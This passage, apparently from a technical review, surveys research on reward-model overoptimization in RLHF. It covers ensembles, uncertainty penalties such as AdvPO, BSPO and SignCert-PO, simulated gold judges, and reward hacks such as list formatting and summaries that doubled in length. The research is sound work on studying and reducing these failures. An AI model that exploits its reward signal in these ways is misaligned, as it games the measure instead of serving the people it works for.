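Zhai and colleagues tested the penalty more cleanly. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to relabel all the comparisons. The reward came from five LoRA adapters on a 350-million-parameter model, trained with the extra term that makes the adapters differ. When the policy maximized the adapters' average score, it overoptimized significantly. Subtracting a penalty for the standard deviation of their scores eliminated the overoptimization across four random seeds.

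The penalized policy ended with a lower proxy score and a higher gold score. A useful penalty should have this effect, because some of the proxy score it removes does not reflect real quality. The researchers think the penalty may also have discouraged good but unfamiliar responses.

They explain the weakness of the KL penalty by looking at individual responses. During training, the KL penalty on each sampled response is β · ln(π/π₀). If the policy gives a bad response half as often as the reference policy does, the penalty is −0.69β, which is a small bonus. At the first step of training the two policies are identical, so the KL penalty is zero for every response, however doubtful its reward. An uncertainty penalty applies even before the policy has moved towards the response.

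The evidence about the uncertainty estimate itself is weaker. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and then hardly distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies. With the diversity term, disagreement kept rising as optimization continued. But the KL divergence also increases as a policy moves away from its starting point, so a simple measure of distance would show the same rise.

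Zhai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions, with reward models of the same size, and reported a large improvement over standard RLHF. But the standard method used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the improvement combines the effects of the ensemble and the penalty. The gold model for this task had only 3 billion parameters. The researchers chose it because it was trained on more data, but that data included the human comparisons used to train the reward models, so any bias in those comparisons could affect both the reward models and the gold model.

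Ahmed and colleagues asked whether an ensemble needs separate models. They compared PPO using the reward from one model, the minimum reward from three separate models, and the minimum reward from three linear heads on one shared model. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and 25% of the labels were wrong. With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. Averaged over three seeds, the shared heads largely avoided the fall and reached gold scores similar to those of the three separate models.

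The shared heads needed only one pass through the training data to prevent overoptimization, whereas three separate models needed at least three passes. The researchers suggest that shared heads work better when the data leave the reward underdetermined, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't train a policy on the average of the three heads, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from taking the minimum.

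They used three members partly because they read the first study as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three and four members, so the full ensemble may have been smaller than ideal. Shared heads matched this ensemble, which is encouraging for developers with limited memory, but the result doesn't establish that they match the best possible ensemble.

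### Fresh labels and larger models

Coste and colleagues called for replications with larger models and other datasets, and asked whether ensembles would help when developers keep collecting labels during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model and even smaller policies, with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and used a KL weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight that had worked with WCO and UWO.

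The most effective strategy was to train one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the policy from the reference policy each round. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. When the researchers increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, averaging and WCO improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling all the data. Some overoptimization remained with every method.

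Unlike the earlier ensembles, these have members trained on different rounds of data. A reward model from the first round was not trained on responses from later policies, so it may give one of them a low score only because it lacks the newer labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds uses the same information more directly. If a developer can get new labels on the current policy's responses, those labels extend the region where the reward model has been validated, while a penalty only keeps the policy inside the existing region.

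Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, reproduced the benefit of ensembles with very little compute. They stored a language model's internal representation of each response and trained small reward models on those representations, which let them train and evaluate 12,000 models in under a day without GPUs. The responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Ensembles significantly improved best-of-n sampling, but the advantage was smaller when only about 5% of the labels were wrong.

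The researchers attribute the improvement to conservative modelling, but they averaged the ten models in each ensemble, which isn't conservative in the sense used here. Their results replicate the benefit of averaging under noisy labels and are consistent with the best-of-n win rates in the first study. The researchers didn't test a penalty on disagreement.

Experiments with larger reward models cast some doubt on what that disagreement measures. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five 8-billion-parameter reward models and found that the standard deviation of their scores was about the same on ordinary chat as on five unfamiliar kinds of text, including mathematics, legal questions and Japanese. On a standard test of reward models, a single model's accuracy was 82.9%. Averaging the five models' scores raised it to 84.8% and UWO raised it to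 84.0%, while taking the minimum lowered it to 82.4%. Arbitrary constants in the models' scores could explain part of both results.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger simulated judge, a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different random seeds. Disagreement between the two reward models correlated at only −0.05 with the gold score on the reference policy's responses, but at −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to make them disagree. The researchers conclude that strong disagreement is a useful warning, but that penalizing small differences may only add noise to training.

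The first correlation is less damaging than it looks because a penalty should be large wherever the reward model is wrong, whether the response is good or bad. If the reward models made errors equally often on good and bad responses, even a perfect estimate of those errors could have no correlation with quality. The second correlation comes from responses that the researchers found by searching for disagreement, so it doesn't measure how many bad responses both reward models overrate.

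Researchers have also continued to work on uncertainty estimates without testing them in reinforcement learning, as in *RewardUQ*. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also focuses on reward prediction and leaves wider tests of policy training and larger models to future work. The evidence comparing a small KL weight with an ensemble to a large KL weight without one still comes mainly from experiments on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

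### How far to trust a simulated judge

A gold model can score every response. Best-of-n sampling in the first study required gold scores for 12.5 million responses, far more than people could have judged. Because the gold score defines the true reward, researchers can tell with certainty where each curve peaks and whether it falls afterwards. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the share of wrong labels, which they can't do with real labellers.

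But the gold model is also a neural network, and its scores can differ from the quality that people care about. The experiments measure whether a policy exploits differences between its reward model and the gold model, so they can miss errors that the two share. If the gold model and the reward models all overrate confident nonsense, the gold score will keep rising as the policy learns to produce it. This is a particular concern in the experiment of Ahmed and colleagues, whose policy, reward models and gold model all came from the same model family.

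Simulated label noise is also easier to handle than human bias. If an experimenter reverses 25% of the labels at random, the better response still wins 75% of the time, so enough data will show which one is better. Human mistakes often favour the same kind of response. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, five reward models trained on their choices will all learn roughly the same bonus for length, about 0.4 points, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4.

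Even if the gold model judged perfectly, the members of an ensemble would still share some errors. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that all the members may err in the same way on responses unlike the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found hacks of this kind with human preference data. Simulations can detect these errors when the gold model doesn't share them, as the unpenalized WCO runs did. But the simulations probably understate how common the errors are in practice, because the labels contain no systematic human bias for every member to learn.

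The difference in size between the judge and the reward model also matters. In the main experiments of Coste and colleagues, the reward models were tiny and made many mistakes that a different random seed might change, which are the easiest kind for an ensemble to detect. A reward model that has learned nearly all it can from its labels will make fewer of these mistakes, and a larger share of its remaining errors may come from the labels themselves. The gains persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, but these were still trained on noisy labels from a gold model about five times their size.

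The sample answers that Coste and colleagues published show that a policy with a high gold score can still give wrong answers. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with WCO and UWO, which came from the runs with the strongest final gold scores, wrote varied and fluent answers. But the WCO policy put the airport 43 miles away and the UWO policy put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

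## Uncertainty signals taken from a single reward model

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, and a developer who downloads a reward model may have only that model and none of its training data. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of uncertainty inside a single model. Most of their methods use the model's features, the few thousand numbers that its head combines in a weighted sum to score a response.

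### A margin from the labelled features

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) argues that the head is less reliable than the features. Pretraining on vast amounts of text makes the features broadly useful, but the head's weights are learned only from preference data. In earlier work, retraining just the last layer of a neural network on cleaner data greatly reduced the network's dependence on spurious correlations.

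To estimate the head's uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues first summarize the features of all the labelled responses in a matrix:

M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

Here e is the feature vector of one response, the sum runs over both responses in every comparison, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. The margin for a new response with features e is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the overall width. Suppose that λ is 1 and that each response has just one active feature, with a value of 1. If 9,999 labelled responses have the same feature as the new one, the margin is 0.01b. With 99 such responses it is 0.1b, and with none it is b. The matrix needs inverting only once. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features, each margin then takes about 17 million multiplications, while running the model takes about 7 billion for every token.

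Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in a score is at most U plus a constant that accounts for error in the features. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, they drop the constant because it is the same for every response, and they choose b by experiment, so U can rank responses by uncertainty but is not guaranteed to bound the error.

The matrix also gives low uncertainty for some features that the comparisons provide no information about. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the labels would give no information about the value of length, but the uncertainty computed from M would still be low for length. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method avoids this problem by building its matrix from the differences between paired responses.

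### One worst case for the whole policy

The obvious way to use the margin is to subtract it from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues instead propose adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which looks for the single least favourable head within the range that b allows and trains the policy against that. They also subtract the average score of a set of baseline responses, such as the ones labellers preferred. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the baseline responses, the least favourable head lowers the policy's advantage over the baseline by

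b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

This penalty is of the same kind as the one in Zhu and colleagues' theorem. It cannot exceed the average of the separate margins, measured from the same baseline, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths.

For example, suppose that half the policy's responses lie one unit above the baseline on a rarely labelled feature and half lie one unit below. If the margin for one unit is 1 point, separate penalties lower the policy's average reward by 1 point, as if both halves were overrated. But a head that overrates the responses above the baseline must underrate the ones below it by the same amount. The average error is therefore zero, and AdvPO applies no penalty.

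The milder penalty responds more slowly to a rare flaw. Suppose that all of the policy's responses have moved 0.3 units along one feature, that 1% of them also have a flaw one unit away along another, and that one unit along either feature has a margin of 1 point. Training depends on how much the penalty increases as a response becomes more likely. Under AdvPO, this increase is only about 0.03 points larger for a flawed response than for an ordinary one, compared with about 0.74 points larger under separate penalties. AdvPO's difference reaches 0.86 points once half the responses have the flaw, so AdvPO, like the KL penalty, acts mainly after the policy has moved.

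### Whether the margin rises with the error

Zhang and colleagues tested the margin on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, using 13-billion-parameter gold models and 7-billion-parameter proxies trained on labels that were partly wrong. They trained policies without a KL penalty to make overoptimization as severe as possible, and recorded samples every ten steps. They then compared the margin with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as one proxy, and with the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models.

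The margin rose on both tasks as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily. Using five such models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues included the 7-billion-parameter ensemble for completeness and claim an advantage only over ensembles of similar total size.

This test resembles the harder one from offline reinforcement learning, because the responses come from a policy that has exploited the proxy. But distance from the reference policy would rise too, as it did with the adapters of Zhai and colleagues. Showing that the margin provides information that distance does not would require comparing responses equally far from the reference policy and checking whether the more overrated ones have larger margins.

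AdvPO prevented the fall in gold reward in the same setup while keeping the KL divergence small. This is a good result, but the baseline had no KL penalty, and a well-chosen penalty might have worked equally well.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on human preferences and gave every method a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-4 compared the responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The table shows AdvPO's wins and losses in percent, with ties making up the rest:

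| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with baseline responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Same margin, subtracted from each response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO without baseline responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO beat every method it was compared with, but on summaries much of its lead seems to come from the baseline responses. Adding them to ordinary PPO reduced AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and removing them from AdvPO made it perform much worse. The summary comparisons used only 100 prompts, so the 16-point lead has a standard error of nearly 10 points. AdvPO also beat the version with separate penalties, but that version had no baseline responses, so the result doesn't establish that using one worst case is better than using separate penalties.

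Subtracting the margin from each response's reward still helped. It beat ordinary PPO by 50% to 30% on summaries and the ensemble penalty by 64% to 26%. A developer with room for one large reward model may therefore do better measuring uncertainty inside it than replacing it with three small ones.

### Staying with wording the reward model has seen

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* takes its uncertainty signal from the tokens in the labelled responses. Its reward model keeps the part that predicts the next token and learns the token distribution of the preference data along with the scores. A token counts as supported if its probability under this distribution is above zero, or in practice above a small threshold. During reinforcement learning, the method (BSPO) assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values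 of supported ones unchanged.

The researchers tested this boundary by pairing responses from training with responses from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, close to its accuracy on held-out data, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. As ordinary methods overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply. BSPO kept this number low, and its policy could move further from the initial policy in KL divergence than a KL-penalized policy could before its gold reward fell.

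This is direct evidence that the validated region and the region a KL budget allows have different shapes. But the boundary is crude, because one unusual token makes a whole response unsupported even if the reward model scores it correctly, and a response made entirely of familiar wording gets no penalty however much the reward model overrates it.

### How small a change would reverse an update

Ono and colleagues need neither the preference data nor a second reward model. They use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its own. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that changes the sign pushes the policy in the wrong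 direction.

Let h_j be the features of response j, h̄ the average features of its group and w the head's weights. The advantage is then

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄).

Changing the weights by a vector δ changes the advantage by δ · (h_j − h̄). For a change of a given length, the effect is largest when δ points along h_j − h̄ or directly against it, and it then equals the length of δ times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

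Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

Any larger change in that direction reverses the update. Ono and colleagues call Δ_j the certified sign-preservation radius. Their method, SignCert-PO, assumes that the head may be wrong by a vector of length up to ε and uses the least favourable advantage in that range:

Ã_j = A_j · (1 − ε/Δ_j).

With ε = 0.2, three responses would fare as follows:

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average features | Δ | Advantage used |
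|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, ordinary features | +1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| High score, unusual features | +1.0 | 10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Score just below average | −0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | +0.3 |

For each batch, SignCert-PO sets ε so that a chosen share of responses have a Δ below ε. The updates for those responses change direction. On the main summarization task, the best share was 40%.

The formula subtracts ε times a response's distance from the group's average features if the response scores above average, and adds that amount if it scores below average. An uncertain low score can therefore make a response more likely. This differs from pessimism as defined by a lower confidence bound, which only lowers uncertain rewards, so the guarantee for pessimistic policies doesn't cover this formula.

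Ono and colleagues give each response its own least favourable head because a shared one could not change a group's total advantage, which is zero whatever the weights are. They also criticize AdvPO for applying one worst case to the average reward, because the resulting penalty acts along a single direction in feature space and can't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. However, the separate worst cases may contradict each other, which is the excessive caution that Zhang and colleagues set out to avoid.

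### What SignCert-PO gains and where the gain comes from

Ono and colleagues trained each policy against a proxy of the same size. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the final policy's response to the dataset's reference answer. P stands for Pythia and Q for Qwen2.5, and the number after each letter is the parameter count.

| Method | Summaries, P 1B | Summaries, Q 1.5B | Summaries, P 2.8B | Summaries, Q 3B | Instructions, Q 1.5B | Instructions, Q 3B |
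|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO, no correction | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO, three models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and took no longer per training step than ordinary GRPO. Its largest lead was with Pythia 1B on summaries. GRPO's 21.0% in that setting includes a fixed KL penalty, with the best of six weights between 0 and 0.2. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 Nano and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, gave different win rates but did not change the order of the methods they compared.

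SignCert-PO did not lead in every setting, however. With Qwen 1.5B on summaries, BSPO was 12 points ahead of SignCert-PO, and GRPO without correction did about as well as SignCert-PO. With the largest models, SignCert-PO beat GRPO by only 1.3 points for Qwen 3B and 1.7 for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Ono and colleagues suggest that small reward models benefit most because they become inaccurate sooner.

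In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, UWO prevented overoptimization in a Pythia policy of similar size, but here it left the Pythia 1B policy worse than the starting model. One of the policy's summaries, of a post about letting a girl down gently, consisted mostly of the word "help". In the main comparison, the ensemble members were smaller than the single reward model, but three full-size members did no better, at 5.9%.

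Several differences could explain the contrast. Ono and colleagues penalized the standard deviation instead of the variance, and they used three members, although the earlier study found that adding a fourth helped noticeably. Arbitrary constants in the members' scores could also distort their spread, and subtracting the group's average afterwards would not correct this. However, UWO beat uncorrected GRPO on both instruction-following tasks, and with Qwen 1.5B it slightly outperformed AdvPO on both kinds of task. Small differences between these methods mean little, because many of the UWO and BSPO figures come from single runs and Ono and colleagues wrote their own implementations of BSPO and AdvPO.

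The best evidence on the validated region comes from Ono and colleagues, who measured during training how often the proxy ranked pairs of the current policy's responses in the same order as the gold model. With Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy under GRPO fell towards 50%, or chance, as the KL divergence grew. Under SignCert-PO it stayed near 60%, and it was higher than under GRPO at every KL divergence they compared. SignCert-PO therefore moved the policy in a direction where the proxy remained more accurate, which a limit on distance alone can't ensure.

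Higher proxy accuracy did not always mean a better policy. For Qwen 1.5B on summaries, raising the share of reversed updates from 10% to 50% increased the proxy's average accuracy from 67% to 72% but lowered the win rate from 66% to 54%. With Pythia 1B and a proxy trained on 2.3 million comparisons, SignCert-PO kept accuracy higher than GRPO did at every setting, but its win rates were between 43% and 56%, compared with 64% for GRPO. Ono and colleagues attribute the weaker results at this scale to the proxy overfitting. A policy can also stay where the reward model is accurate by improving very little.

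Early stopping would also have recovered much of the gain. The GRPO policy peaked at 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO's main advantage in this setting is that a developer doesn't need a gold score to know when to stop.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on estimating uncertainty for each response. Ono and colleagues tried a version that replaces the distance ‖h_j − h̄‖ with the same number for every response, so that only the size of the advantage matters, and it won 54.3% of the time. Of the 39 points that SignCert-PO gained over GRPO, about 33 therefore came from discounting or reversing updates for responses with scores close to average, and about 6 came from taking each response's features into account.

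An example in the same work had suggested a larger role for the features. Ono and colleagues set up a choice among eight actions, two of which the proxy badly overrated, and gave the overrated actions features that none of the others had. SignCert-PO identified these two actions easily. In the language model runs, however, the distance between a response's features and the group average varied much less from response to response than the advantage did.

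Ono and colleagues also found that SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. At a KL weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than GRPO with the same weight. One likely reason for the collapse is that Δ_j compares a response only with others from the current policy. Once every response in the group has the same flaw, the flaw is part of the average features and no longer makes any response look unusual. The KL penalty, by contrast, still measures the distance from the original policy.

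Correcting the reward model during training was nearly as effective. Ono and colleagues tested off-policy corrected reward modelling, which retrains the reward model on data reweighted to match the policy's current responses. This alone raised GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%.

### Penalizing novelty in the reward model's features

Yu and colleagues take their signal from random network distillation, a technique for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. It trains a predictor to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network. The predictor does well on inputs like those it has seen and badly on new ones, so its error can serve as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. *From Curiosity to Caution* reverses the sign and replaces the random network with part of the reward model. The method has three steps:

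1. Collect the policy's responses to ordinary prompts, without labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the features that one of the reward model's inner layers computes for each response.
3. When choosing among new responses, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each score.

They call this penalty caution and tested it with best-of-n sampling on reasoning problems, where a correct answer defines the true reward. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the responses. The predictor trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The other two benchmarks were MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Accuracy at 512 samples was as follows:

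| Benchmark | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K and at 11.5% and 17.3% on the other two benchmarks, then declined as more samples were drawn. Adding the penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. It also raised the peak to 82.6%, which is higher than stopping the search early could have achieved with the reward alone. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty slowed the decline, but ignoring the reward and picking the response with the smallest prediction error worked better.

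Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. On tasks far beyond its training data, the reward model gives higher scores to responses that look careful and detailed, whether or not they are right. The penalty doesn't use the score, so it avoids this bias. With 512 samples on BIG-Bench Hard, a high score evidently indicated a worse response, and adding the score to the penalty brought back part of the bias.

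### Reward uncertainty or typicality

If a signal selects good answers without using the reward, it must measure something besides reward uncertainty. The simplest explanation is that the penalty favors typical responses, and a typical response from a competent model is more likely to be right than an elaborate outlier. Format probably contributes too. The GSM8K prompts included an instruction to put the final number after a special mark, and Yu and colleagues show high-scoring wrong answers that omitted the mark. They note that the penalty alone at least filters out responses in the wrong format.

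Their theoretical result depends on the same link between typicality and reliability. It assumes that all of the reward model's errors lie in directions of feature space that the predictor's training data do not cover, which makes novelty and reward uncertainty coincide. If a reward model overrates long answers and the policy often writes them, those answers are typical and caution would not lower their scores.

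Some evidence suggests that the type of novelty matters. On GSM8K with 512 samples, the best penalty based on the reward model's features reached 81.0% accuracy. The best one based on a random network reached 74.9%, not far above the 71.2% for the reward alone in that comparison. The feature-based penalty therefore depends on differences that the reward model represents. Rare wording that hardly changes those features would lower a response's score only slightly, which makes this penalty more selective than a KL penalty.

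However, larger predictors lowered the final accuracy from about 82% to between 78% and 80%, even though they roughly halved the prediction error. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors could also reproduce unfamiliar features. The size of the penalty thus depends on the predictor's limits, which have no fixed relation to how wrong the reward is.

One way to tell reward uncertainty from typicality is to ask what new labels would do, since they should reduce the uncertainty but leave typicality unchanged. Suppose a developer adds a few hundred labelled examples of a suspicious kind of response and retrains the reward model:

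| Method | Source of the signal | Effect of the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | Features of labelled responses | The margin shrinks |
| BSPO | Wording of labelled responses | The wording becomes supported |
| SignCert-PO | Scores and features within a group | No direct effect |
| Caution | Features of unlabelled responses | No direct effect |

In the earlier example with λ = 1, the AdvPO margin for a feature falls from b with no labelled examples to about 0.06b after 300 labelled responses with that feature. This margin is the closest of the four signals to reward uncertainty, though it doesn't detect errors in the features. BSPO's signal depends on which texts people labelled, but it doesn't distinguish a phrase with one label from one with a thousand once both are above the threshold.

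New labels affect SignCert-PO and caution only by changing the reward model. Ono and colleagues validated their radius in another way. When they added random noise to all the reward model's weights, the rank correlation between Δ_j and how often the advantage kept its sign was 0.72. Responses with a larger Δ_j were also more likely to have an advantage of the same sign under the gold model. But any response that scores far from the average is likely to do well on both tests, and stability under random noise doesn't reveal a mistake the model learned firmly from its data.

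Ono and colleagues also derive a version of their radius that would account for the labels. It replaces the distance ‖h_j − h̄‖ with the standard deviation of the advantage under a Bayesian last layer fitted to the comparisons. This requires the reward model's training data, which SignCert-PO was designed to work without. A developer with only a finished reward model can measure how unusual or fragile a score is, but has no record of which responses people labeled.

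Hahami and colleagues go further and argue that standard reward models provide no principled measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tries to provide one using conformal prediction. It trains a reward model to predict quantiles and calibrates the resulting intervals so that they contain the target at a guaranteed rate. Such guarantees normally require new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses, so intervals calibrated on responses from the reference policy can become too narrow as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

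## Experiments with human preferences and panels of AI judges

Human comparisons are a harder test of ensembles than labels from a simulated judge. Panels of language models from different developers are also a harder test, because their members differ in pretraining data and design as well as in random seeds.

### Disagreement and error on human comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries. All members started from the same pretrained language model, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but each had its own random head and trained on its own random half of the comparisons, counted twice.

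They first used disagreement to decide which labels to collect. From a pool of about 93,000 comparisons, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 at random and revealed the human label for the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons, though it should have been if disagreement showed where the ensemble lacked data. Two other selection rules did no better.

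To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability that a labeller prefers one summary to another, which can't be determined from a single human label. They trained an oracle model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and compared the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement among members explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

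In Lu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, the better estimates reached between 0.58 and 0.82. Arbitrary constants in the members' scores can't explain the difference, because they cancel when a model predicts a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Gleave and Irving suspect that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay too similar, and recommend pretraining several.

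The same ensembles were well calibrated. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, it won about 70% of the time. But calibration tests total uncertainty, and much of the uncertainty in these data came from labellers disagreeing with each other. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated even if its ensemble gives little information about where more data would help.

These results come from a single task, and the correlations were measured on summaries much like those in the training data, whereas a penalty matters most after the policy has moved away from such data. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that there is more to detect through disagreement on open-ended questions than on summaries, but their evidence for this comes from a simulated judge.

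### Reward models that agree until training begins

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much separate pretraining helps. For each of three tasks, they had 25 reward models of each size, made by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models five times each. Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. In the third, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward model predicted whether the article supported each summary.

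Although these models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, they differed when used to select responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points higher than an average summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from different runs.

The selecting model overestimated the improvement by 0.53 points, judging by scores from models from different runs. Scores from models from its own run showed only 0.25 points of this overestimate. Both figures are probably too low, because all these models learned from the same human comparisons and may share errors from them.

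Two models from the same pretraining run also ranked the same summary first out of 64 in only 43% of cases, and two from different runs did so in 26%. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, compared the selected response with an ordinary one from the starting policy. The table shows how often the selected response won, using ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models to choose among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers:

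| Rule | Summaries, separate pretraining | Summaries, shared pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

With a single reward model, the win rate was 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% in dialogue. Averaging five models helped in every case, and pretraining them separately more than doubled the gain on summaries. The cautious rules did slightly worse than the mean, except with smaller reward models on summaries, where they did better by about a point or less.

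Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The next table shows the average T5-XXL score for Reddit summaries as the weight of the KL penalty fell from 0.03 to 0.01. The ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |
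| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |

Weakening the KL penalty lets the policy earn more proxy reward, so if the T5-XXL score falls as the penalty weakens, the policy is overoptimizing. With 770-million-parameter reward models, only the separately pretrained ensemble avoided this, and with 220-million-parameter models no method did. Larger reward models helped at least as much as ensembles here, although the 3-billion-parameter models might also have failed with an even weaker penalty.

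Subtracting the standard deviation seldom improved on averaging in reinforcement learning either. Among the 68 pairs of published runs that differ only in this respect, the penalized run had the higher T5-XXL score in 20 (15 of 30 on summaries and 5 of 38 in dialogue). Most differences were small. Two runs with the same KL weight can also end at different distances from the starting policy, so some penalized policies may have scored lower because they moved less.

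In one setting, summarization with 220-million-parameter reward models that shared their pretraining, the penalty did raise the score at all five KL weights. This fits the much more favourable results of Coste and colleagues, whose main reward models were even smaller and also shared their pretraining.

All these scores come from a judge trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for their largest reward models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 judged each pair of responses eight times in each order. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than those of the original judge, T5-XXL, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. People supplied the labels in this study but did not judge the final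 outputs.

### Reward hacks that ensembles did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs differed sharply from both the starting policy's outputs and the labelled responses. They found five, and ensembles prevented none of them:

- In dialogue, answers turned into lists. About 8% of the labelled responses were lists, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were.
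- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but these were still much shorter than what the policy ended up writing.
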